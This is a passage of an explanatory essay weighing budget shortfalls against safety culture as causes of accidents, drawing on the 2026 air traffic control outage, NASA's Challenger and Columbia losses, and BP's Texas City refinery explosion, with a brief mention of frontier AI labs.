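# Budgets, safety culture and accidents in high-risk technology organisations

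## What "budget" and "safety culture" mean, and how either could cause an accident

When a dangerous technology fails, investigators and critics usually blame either a shortage of money and staff or managers who let hazards go despite having enough of both. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because a larger budget won't make a manager heed warnings, and a new manager still needs inspectors to inspect a plant. This dispute recurs in the history of spaceflight, oil, aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and it now extends to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that these companies are prone to the gradual drift that preceded earlier technological disasters, however capable their models become.

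The dispute took its usual form after a fault spread through the communications network behind US air traffic control on 13 November 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy halted take-offs nationwide for four hours as a precaution, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 20,000 flights. Duffy then raised his request to Congress for modernisation money from $30 billion to $50.1 billion, but members of both parties first wanted to know how his department had spent the $12.5 billion Congress had approved in 2025 (Rosenberg, 2026, *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*). Duffy blamed "25, 30 years of a lack of investment" (Hindustan Times, *Sean Duffy Made the Call to Shut Down Flights*). Representative Jim Himes called it "a prioritization problem". Two senior House Democrats said $9.1 billion of earlier funding was still unspent (Gulf News,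 *US transport chief defends flight halt, seeks billions for aviation upgrades*); the department replied that it had allocated the whole $12.5 billion to projects due to finish by the end of 2028.

The failure began in the modernisation programme. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports what Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress. He said a technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install a piece of equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, did not realise that the fibre-optic line he was connecting to had a fault, and forced the change through. A flood of signals then overwhelmed the network. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Congress had already funded the upgrade, so a shortage of money does not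 explain why the technician pressed on, though decades of low investment may well be why one router in Arkansas could stop flights across the country.

### Budget level, safety allocation and staff

An organisation's budget level is its total money, staff, equipment and, in AI labs, computing power. Its safety allocation is the part it spends on finding and controlling hazards. Duffy's request shows how much the two can differ. According to Gulf News, $10.1 billion would go to air traffic control technology, about $10 billion to renovating passenger terminals, and the rest to other airport works, control centres and towers. Senator Ted Cruz, who thought Duffy had spent the earlier money well, told him that parts of the new request were "well beyond the safety ambit".

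Safety spending also has to go to the right hazards. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions, rather than everyday injuries such as falls. A company can neglect process safety by letting its pipes corrode, even if it spends freely on handrails and gloves.

Staffing likewise involves both how many people an organisation employs and what they are able to judge. The travel journalist Peter Greenberg addressed the numbers in CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed*, saying that 311 of 313 air traffic control centres lack enough staff and that the FAA lacks the inspectors to oversee its contractors. But an extra inspector at El Dorado would have helped only if they could recognise a bad line. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how NASA cut its safety staff and shifted oversight to contractors to save money,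 and lost expertise along with the posts. Such an organisation can refill the posts in a year and still lack people able to challenge a contractor's analysis.

### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl accident. It spread quickly, with little agreement on what it meant. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general.

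This definition is too broad to distinguish the effects of money from those of culture. The panel counted adequate funding, experienced staff and freedom from undue haste among the features of a good safety culture. A plant that underfunds maintenance therefore has a poor safety culture by definition, and it is impossible to say which of the two caused an accident there. A narrower definition avoids this problem by limiting safety culture to the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats hazards, warnings and dissent.

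Explaining an accident by culture can also be circular. The panel held that a plant's long-run safety record reflects its culture. That may be true, but an investigator who infers a bad culture from an explosion cannot then name that culture as the explosion's cause. The evidence of a bad culture has to come from before the accident. The panel knew that operators would say "this is what we do already", and it proposed tangible indicators such as the backlog of work orders. But a backlog can just as easily result from a lack of money. How managers responded when someone raised a concern is better evidence of culture.

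Safety climate, the usual measure of safety culture, is what staff say about safety priorities in a survey at one moment. Vaughan doubts that any survey can measure safety culture, because insiders often cannot see the assumptions they share. When NASA's contractor surveyed the agency after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, only 40 per cent of staff responded. She prefers outside observers who spend time in the organisation, attend its meetings and read its documents. Such fieldwork is slow, whereas a survey can cover hundreds of sites before anything goes wrong at any of them.

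### Complacency and production pressure

Managers are complacent when they believe, because of past success, that a hazard is under control but have no current evidence that it is. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Arkansas installation had caused such havoc when 68 earlier ones had passed without incident, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. A good record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare accident is under control. If every installation had an independent one-in-fifty chance of bringing down the network, 68 in a row would still pass without incident about a quarter of the time.

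Production pressure is pressure to meet schedule, output or cost targets that competes with safety work. Barkett and colleagues describe its main effect as a shift in the burden of proof. People who urge caution must show that the work is dangerous, whereas before, its advocates had to show that it was safe. Lack of money is one source of this pressure, but new money with a deadline attached can also make it worse. Duffy told senators, "We have to go safe, but we have to go fast," while asking for the largest sum yet. The Government Accountability Office had warned in September that speeding up the modernisation, though necessary, added risk.

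### Normalisation of deviance

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because it has not yet caused an accident. Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006), the agency accepted one anomaly in a part, then more and more, until flying with the damage became routine.

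The process starts when engineers find a part behaving in a way its designers did not expect, examine it and make a decision that looks reasonable, which is to tolerate the risk. Nothing bad happens, and that decision becomes the precedent for the next one. Later evidence hides the trend. When a clean result follows a bad one, the problem looks fixed. An unusually bad result comes with unusual circumstances, so nobody expects it again. Once the anomaly turns up regularly, people take this as a sign that the machine is working as predicted. Newcomers who object usually go along after hearing the reasoning.

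Normalisation of deviance can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but in the archives she found an agency that consistently followed its own decision procedure. Flight Safety Australia's *safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) quotes her 1996 book as finding "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy". The deviance was in the part, which did not behave as its designers had expected. Following the rules even added to the danger, because people who had completed every review believed they had done everything possible for safety. Writers often use the phrase more loosely, for crews who skip a checklist until skipping it becomes a habit. Stricter enforcement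 might cure that, but it would have done little in the case Vaughan studied.

Vaughan found that everyone at the agency knew about the problem, but senior reviewers relied on analyses from the same project groups whose judgement had shifted. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and the chain of reporting obscure how serious a problem is, even when the facts are available to everyone.

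### Four ways money and culture can lead to an accident

Money and culture can connect to an accident in at least four ways, and extra funding would do something different in each.

| Causal structure | Example | Likely effect of more money alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money acts directly | An agency cannot afford enough inspectors, so nobody checks a contractor's work | Risk falls, if the agency hires inspectors |
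| Culture acts directly | Managers have data showing that a flight route is dangerous and leave it in place | Little or none |
| Money acts through culture | After years of tight budgets, engineers stop asking for tests that would delay the schedule | Risk falls slowly, as habits recover |
| A third cause drives both | Owners who care mainly about output trim the safety budget and promote managers who deliver | Gains fade while the owners' priorities stay the same |

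The midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025 comes close to being a case where safety culture directly caused an accident. A helicopter route there left at most 75 feet between helicopters and jets landing on one runway. The FAA neither moved the route nor did enough to warn pilots after a similar near miss in 2013, according to WTOP News' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, listed the failure to act on safety recommendations as part of the probable cause. Its chair told senators that many people had been too afraid of retaliation to speak to investigators, according to AVweb's *NTSB Chair Slams FAA Safety Culture in Senate Hearing*. The FAA began restricting the shared airspace immediately after the crash, which suggests that this remedy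 did not require a larger budget.

In Fox 5 DC's *FAA official acknowledges warning signs before deadly DCA crash*, Bedford admits that the FAA had data showing "a bad design", but adds that advanced collision-avoidance technology needs funding from Congress. The FAA had also refused a supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport, which looks more like production pressure than a lack of money or indifference to safety.

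Vaughan's account of NASA is the fullest argument that budgets affect safety by changing an organisation's culture. She writes that political and budgetary decisions made outside the agency turned its technical culture into a "culture of production", in which cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. If she is right, NASA's managers did have the fault their critics described, but new managers under the same constraints would probably have developed it too.

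An outside cause that affects both budget and safety culture is harder to detect. Senator Tammy Duckworth reminded Duffy that President Trump had spoken of telling him to spend "as little as you can" on the old air traffic system until the new one was ready. Duffy replied that Trump wanted to avoid half-measures. Taken literally, such an instruction would reduce the maintenance budget and also lead managers to think maintenance matters less. Budget and culture would both get worse, and a study of many organisations could link each of them to accidents without identifying their shared cause.

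### Whether management can prevent the accident at all

Both explanations assume that a richer or better-run organisation would have avoided the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow denied this for some technologies in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. His theory applies to systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow, and where events move too fast, with too little slack, for anyone to intervene in time. He argued that in such systems small faults will eventually combine into a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Perrow to describe failure as a "normal" behaviour of the system that can occur even when every component works as intended. Extra safety equipment may not help, because it adds interactions of its own; in the November shutdown the flood of signals arose on a backup line. The standard example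 of Perrow's theory is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but Barkett and colleagues find that the accident followed years of informal workarounds, which better management might have caught. The theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen, so it fits a plant that fails once in ten years as well as one that fails once in ten thousand.

High-reliability research began from the opposite observation. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, an electricity company and the FAA's air traffic control, all of which ran complex and hazardous operations with remarkably few accidents. They found staff who looked hard for small errors, trained constantly and, in an emergency, deferred to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. These findings seem to favour culture, although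 constant training and spare staff are also expensive. The researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools of thought against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent record, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's.

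### Questions for each case

Five questions help to establish which explanation fits a particular accident.

- Was money short where the failure began? The unit that did the work, or the one that should have checked it, may be poor inside a rich organisation.
- What would the missed precaution have cost? The sum has to include delay, since a cheap test that holds up a launch for a month is expensive to the people running the schedule. If the full cost was small, lack of money is a poor explanation.
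- Who knew? Some people may have had the facts without seeing the danger in them, and others may have seen the danger and failed to persuade anyone.
- Who could stop the work? Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or unit to halt work on safety grounds. It is worth little if those who hold it expect to suffer for using it.
- What changed when more money arrived? If the hazard persisted, the shortage was probably not the main cause. If it disappeared, the answer depends on whether the organisation also replaced its managers or rewrote its procedures at the same time, as organisations often do after a disaster.

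## NASA: the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost two space shuttles in flight, *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 and *Columbia* on 1 February 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. On *Challenger*, hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. On *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate the first accident, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated the second. The astronaut Sally Ride served on both panels.

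Ride noticed "echoes" of *Challenger* in the new evidence, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) devoted a chapter of its report to them. Both times, NASA had flown for years with a known fault, and managers overruled worried engineers shortly before the accident. Between the accidents, the agency flew 87 missions, changed its leaders and structure, spent heavily on recovery and then cut the shuttle's budget. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of whether an organisation keeps failing in the same way when its budget and managers change.

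### The O-rings and the decision to launch

Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed the joint between them. The designers did not expect hot gas to erode these rings. When it did, engineers judged the damage tolerable, which began the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described. NASA had listed the joint among the parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle, but later moved it to a less serious category on the grounds that the second ring provided a backup. In the month before *Challenger*'s last launch, NASA marked the erosion problem as closed in its reporting system.

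NASA had a warning about cold weather in January 1985, when a shuttle stood on the pad through three exceptionally cold nights. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded the first rubber ring and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work got low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. NASA's budget that year was about $7.6 billion, so lack of money is a poor explanation for not testing the rings in the cold. Managers had classed the problem as minor, and they gave time and money to those they classed as serious.

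The cold had returned by the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. In a conference call, 34 people at three sites discussed the recommendation. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said he knew the cold made things worse but had no data to quantify it. Thiokol's managers then withdrew for a private discussion, in which a senior vice-president told those present to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Only the managers voted, and they chose to launch. Nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

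No safety officer took part in the call before the Challenger launch, because nobody had thought to invite one. The Rogers Commission described NASA's safety system as "silent". It criticised weak rules for reporting problems, poor analysis of trends, misleading statements about which parts were critical, and the absence of safety staff from important discussions. Lack of money contributed to these failings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, budget shortages before 1986 had led NASA to cut its safety staff, and those who remained lacked influence and independence. The rising flight rate also left the agency so short of spare parts that technicians took them from one shuttle to launch another. More safety staff might well have spotted the trend in O-ring damage, but having more of them would not have made managers think to invite one to the call.

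### Money and staff between the accidents

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again. The recovery, including a replacement shuttle, cost $12 billion, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). NASA opened a new safety office at its headquarters and put each shuttle through many layers of inspection. By early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, people at the agency felt that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that the safety programme was bloated. NASA set a target of cutting the shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year for five years.

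The cuts went deeper than that, partly because of the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the station had to come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency from 1992 to 2001, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap".

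| | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget, in 2002 dollars | $17.1 billion | $14.9 billion | −13% |
| Shuttle budget, in 2002 dollars | $4.9 billion | $3.3 billion | −33% |
| Shuttle workforce, including contractors | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA's own employees on the shuttle | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at NASA headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

The board estimated that the shuttle programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade. The table shows a loss of one third, based on the board's figures for what Congress approved and the inflation adjustment NASA applied to its whole budget. The figures probably differ because the board's chart starts in 1991, when the cuts began. On either estimate, the programme lost a far larger share of its purchasing power than NASA as a whole. NASA's own staff, who were supposed to check the contractors,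 also shrank faster than the contractor workforce.

In 1996 NASA handed most of the shuttle's operation to one company, United Space Alliance, and moved from inspecting the work directly to monitoring it from a distance. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. An advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, had provided the justification in 1995 by calling the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". NASA's standing safety panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

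It is hard to say when saving money became dangerous. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration attributed the early savings mainly to greater efficiency, and another review that year called them a "healthy tightening up". In July 1999 a single mission had two close calls. The team Goldin appointed to investigate found that some technical areas each depended on one person, and it warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA accepted in 2000 that it had cut too many staff and began hiring again. The board found "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets of the 1990s had threatened safe operation, but it thought that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

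NASA's total budget is a poor guide to its safety. In 2002 dollars, it was $11.6 billion in 1985, the year before the *Challenger* accident, and $14.9 billion, over a quarter more, in 2002, the year before the *Columbia* accident. The budget was much larger still in January 1967, when Apollo spending was close to its peak and three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA had no central safety office at the time, only a loose network run by contractors and project offices.

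### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at very low temperatures, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the tiles protecting the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the launch had they known this would happen. But the shuttle returned safely, as did later flights, with an average of 143 dents per flight.

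The foam that destroyed *Columbia* came from a ramp on the left side of the strut that attached the shuttle to the tank. Cameras first recorded foam loss from this ramp in 1983. NASA's rules required such a problem to be solved, or shown to be harmless, before the next flight. Managers closed the case because technicians had repaired the shuttle, without establishing why the foam had come off. After a third loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said it was not a safety issue. By then many at NASA saw foam loss as a cause of longer repairs between flights. Because tile repairs were routine, the agency had budgeted for them from the start.

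In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a piece of the ramp about a foot long broke off and dented a booster. The photographic analysts recommended treating it as an in-flight anomaly, the category NASA had used for every earlier loss from the ramp that it knew of. The managers declined and asked the tank project to find the cause by early December, after the next launch. They then let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight. At the review for the next launch, the tank's project manager argued for flying and wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office could have objected, but it instead estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It had reached this figure by leaving out three known losses and counting the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam. The board estimated a loss on about one flight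 in ten.

NASA could have obtained better information at little cost. When the board asked it to look through its existing film, the agency found two foam losses from the ramp that it had missed at the time. In 1990 two outside researchers, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, had estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in a thousand flights, and that 15 per cent of the tiled area accounted for 85 per cent of this risk. NASA thanked them and praised the work, but in the board's view never made full use of it. Lack of money limited NASA's ability to replace or toughen the tiles, but it does not explain why the agency failed to count the foam losses on its own film.

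### A deadline set to control costs

By 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House threatened to halt its expansion unless NASA proved that it could keep to a budget and a schedule. To save money, the agency agreed to limit the shuttle to four flights a year. It calculated that at this rate it could deliver Node 2, the module that would complete the American part of the station, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers chose it, but NASA did not move it when technical problems used up the spare time. By late 2002 NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

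Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. In the shuttle and station managers' monthly briefings to the administrator, more than half of the slides usually dealt with the days of slack remaining. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the board believed the staff who said there was. One worker said it was difficult not to let the schedule affect decisions, even subconsciously.

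NASA did spend more money in response, arranging for people to work through the winter holidays and approving a third shift at the Kennedy Space Center, where technicians prepared the shuttles. But it intended this extra work to protect the launch date, so the work would have done little to give engineers more time to study the foam. When foam struck the shuttle in October 2002, the next shuttle had to fetch a crew from the station before they exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. A delay to investigate the foam would have threatened both that limit and Node 2's launch date.

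### The refused photographs

The day after *Columbia*'s launch, analysts reviewing the film saw a large piece of foam hit the left wing but could not see how much damage it had done. Engineers at Kennedy asked the Department of Defense, which could photograph spacecraft in orbit, to take pictures. Shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels".

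A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, then asked for images through the engineering department at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but did not explain how to do so. To prove this need, the engineers had to show that the wing might be badly damaged, which they could not do without the images. The Thiokol engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

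Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, said repeatedly that foam was a maintenance issue, but she doubted NASA's reasoning for that view. During the flight she looked up the argument managers had used to keep flying after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email. But she had been present when they accepted it. She was also responsible for preparing the next launch, which an open inquiry into foam might have delayed.

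The engineers' analysis reached Ham in a weakened form. They had estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. They did not mention in their 40-minute briefing that they needed better images, and a manager condensed the briefing to a three-minute item for Ham's team. When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers said nothing. The safety representatives at these meetings listened and agreed.

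The photographs should have cost NASA little, since the Defense Department already had the equipment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes NASA's refusal to request them to a belief that they were unnecessary. Managers had decided that the foam strike was a maintenance problem before the analysis began. They also assumed, without studying the question, that they could do nothing about a damaged wing in orbit. The board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. The photographs could have affected NASA's schedule more than its budget. Serious damage would have disrupted the next launches and therefore the delivery of Node 2 to the space station. *Columbia* itself was due to fly to the station that autumn.

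NASA had behaved differently in December 1988, on the second flight after it resumed launches. Debris hit *Atlantis* during the ascent, and the next day mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. *Atlantis* had lost a tile and survived, possibly only because a thick aluminium plate lay underneath. *Columbia* carried no arm on its last flight, but its managers could have asked for outside help. In 1988 the shuttle programme had more money and staff than in 2003, and the *Challenger* accident was more recent. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences, although the recent accident seems more relevant to a decision about whether to look at the damage.

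Giving Ham's team more money in 2003 would probably not have changed the answer. A better-funded programme might still have tested what foam does to a wing before the flight, which would have given the engineers the numbers their managers demanded. It might also have had more experienced analysts. Boeing, which ran the Crater model, had recently moved the work from California to Houston. NASA knew that this increased the risk, because few of the experienced engineers wanted to relocate. The board blamed such disruption on years of staff cuts and reorganisation. Even so, nobody in Houston called the old team in California to ask whether the model suited such a large piece of foam.

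Some of the failures were unrelated to funding. NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day during a mission, but it did not, because managers had decided that daily meetings were unnecessary.

### Whom to blame

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board summed up its explanation as "History is cause". Like Vaughan's, the explanation begins with the White House and Congress, which accepted NASA's ambitious plans but limited its budget. The agency's leaders tried to carry out all of the plans more cheaply instead of dropping some. The resulting cuts and reorganisations weakened the safety offices and complicated the chain of command. Managers working in that organisation then accepted the foam strikes as normal and refused requests for photographs.

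Some critics had warned that the shuttle's budget threatened safety well before the *Columbia* accident. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that cuts were creating the biggest threat to crews since *Challenger*. He objected to saving money by ending a system in which NASA's engineers and a contractor's checked each other's work. In 2001 five senators called the shuttle's budget "dangerously inadequate". In its 2003 budget request NASA reduced its five-year plan for shuttle upgrades from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion, mainly because shuttle operating costs had risen.

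These warnings were largely right about the condition of the shuttle programme, but fully funding the upgrades NASA requested would not have saved *Columbia*. The list NASA gave Congress in 2000 covered engines, power units, cockpit electronics, tyres and the welding of the fuel tank's metal shell. Nothing on it would have kept the foam attached or strengthened the wing. Garcia's concern about independent checks is closer to what went wrong, since a strong independent team might have challenged the case for flying with loose foam.

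Others thought the main problem was management. In 2001 a task force reviewing the space station condemned NASA's management structure, culture and cost control. President Bush then appointed Sean O'Keefe, a senior budget official who said he was not a rocket scientist, to run the agency. The board thought the appointment showed that the White House saw NASA's main problems as managerial and financial. The belief that NASA needed better management led to the policy of judging it by a fixed launch date, which put more pressure on the people deciding whether foam was dangerous.

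The case against particular managers is strongest for the two final decisions. Mulloy and Ham both heard that their engineers were worried, and neither made it easy for them to object. The board held individuals responsible for their actions but argued that replacing them would not solve the problem, since different people had made much the same mistake 17 years earlier. The physicist Richard Feynman, while serving on the Rogers Commission, had compared launching with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The board rejected this comparison because NASA's managers did not think they were gambling with lives.

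The board's explanation fits the evidence better than either simpler one, but it probably overstates how much tight budgets shaped the culture. The board itself traced NASA's excessive confidence and resistance to outside advice to the moon landings, when the agency was rich and successful. Later shortages made these habits more dangerous by removing people who might have checked them. The link between the cuts and Ham's decision is also an inference from documents and interviews. Two losses in 113 flights are too few, on their own, to show whether the risk rose as funding fell.

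### How long extra safety money lasts

Organisations usually put money into safety after a disaster, but the pressure to get on with other work returns as the memory fades. NASA's extra spending after *Challenger* was already under attack by 1991. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board as having "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

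The years without an accident made savings easier to justify. Kraft's committee used the shuttle's good record to argue that NASA could safely reduce its oversight. Soon afterwards, in 1996, Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned over Goldin's decision to move its management back to Houston, which restored the arrangement that the Rogers Commission had criticised. O'Connor used the same record to defend the newer structure, arguing that it had worked for ten years without a mishap.

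Control of the safety budget mattered as well as its size. The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority across the whole agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but safety staff at its field centres still depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that these staff were not independent and recommended central funding, which NASA never adopted. By 2003 the shuttle programme was in effect buying its safety services from the centres and deciding how much it needed, so it could buy less when it had to save money.

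The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore asked for more than an increase in funds. It wanted headquarters to pay directly for all shuttle safety work, and it proposed a separate engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, an arrangement it had admired in the Navy's submarine programme. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have the sole power to waive technical requirements. If such an authority had existed in October 2002, the managers who needed to meet the Node 2 date could not have decided on their own that the loss of a foot-long piece of foam was routine.

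## BP: the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Unlike NASA, which relied on Congress for its money, BP was a profitable company. Its refinery at Texas City, near Houston, made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. The refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, after years of budget cuts under BP and the previous owner, Amoco. Afterwards, BP promised to spend heavily on safety. Five years later, a blowout at one of its wells destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

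The refinery accident began as operators restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, its safety valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors, all of them in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent.

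### A quarter off the budget

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. That year its chief executive told the company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25 per cent from the 1998 level by 2001. The manager of one BP refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target within a year. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45 per cent. Amoco had already been cutting costs there for years, and maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999.

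In 2002 a new site director found the plant "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. BP's analysts then traced the plant's poor condition to a decade of low maintenance spending. But that October the head of refining announced that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded told supervisors to make further savings. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for dealing with breakdowns. The planned improvements were mostly to docks, storage tanks and utilities, rather than to the units where an explosion was most likely.

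In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25 per cent cut, this time in the refinery's capital budget for 2005. The plant's manager objected and got less than half of the money back. Texas City looked expensive to BP's management in London, and in 2003 executives had complained that its profits did not justify the capital it used. The plant spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, but this could not show that it was spending enough, because a neglected plant needs more maintenance than a sound one.

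### Training, staffing and sleep

The cuts reduced training for the operators who ran the tower. Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the training budget for its group of sites south of Houston, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. Texas City received about 60 per cent of these resources. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching, and operators had no simulator for practising a difficult start-up. The head of training said managers had resisted buying simulators mainly because of the cost.

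BP had also merged two control-room jobs into one in 1999, and later gave the same operator a third unit to run. BP estimated that running all three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, one operator had to run all three and manage the start-up. A 2001 review had called for a second operator during start-ups, but managers did not apply this to the section containing the tower.

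The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident. As pressure in the tower rose, operators kept trying to relieve it and did not realise that the tower was too full. BP had no policy on fatigue, and its contract with the union set a minimum number of working hours but no maximum.

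### The vent stack

The vent was an obsolete design from the 1950s. A safer system would have caught the liquid in a large drum and burned off the remaining gas in a flare. In 1993 Amoco rejected a $400 million project that would have removed such vents from the whole refinery. In 1997 it replaced this vent with similar equipment, although its own standards called for a flare.

BP had a cheaper opportunity to replace the older unit's vent in 2002, when it was building a flare for a neighbouring unit. Engineers asked whether to make the flare's pipe large enough to serve both units. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The $150,000 was only the difference in the cost of the pipe, and replacing the vent would have cost more. Another project that year might have connected the older unit to a flare, but its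 estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, and managers reduced it to what they needed to meet pollution limits. Budget cuts also delayed a study of the older unit's safety valves that was already about ten years overdue.

### What BP could have done cheaply

Several other precautions would have cost little. BP put the trailers beside the unit because the site was convenient for contractors working across the road. Managers did not clear the area of people who were not needed for the start-up, as BP's rules required. They also knew that the tower's gauge, a sight glass (used to check the level by eye) and a pressure valve were faulty. Repairs would have been cheap compared with a refinery's profits, though they might have delayed the start-up.

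Overfilling the tower had become routine. In more than three-quarters of the start-ups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and operators had not reported it. BP's computer system could alert managers when a unit went outside its safe limits, but nobody had turned on the reporting feature or set an upper limit for the tower. This is normalisation of deviance in the looser sense, though managers had let the written procedure fall out of date and allowed staff to skip steps.

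### A good injury record

BP's managers judged safety largely by the injury rate, the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The rate is a poor measure of process safety, because a corroded pipe or a broken alarm injures nobody until it leads to an accident. The rate also leaves out deaths. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Three workers died there that year, and leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

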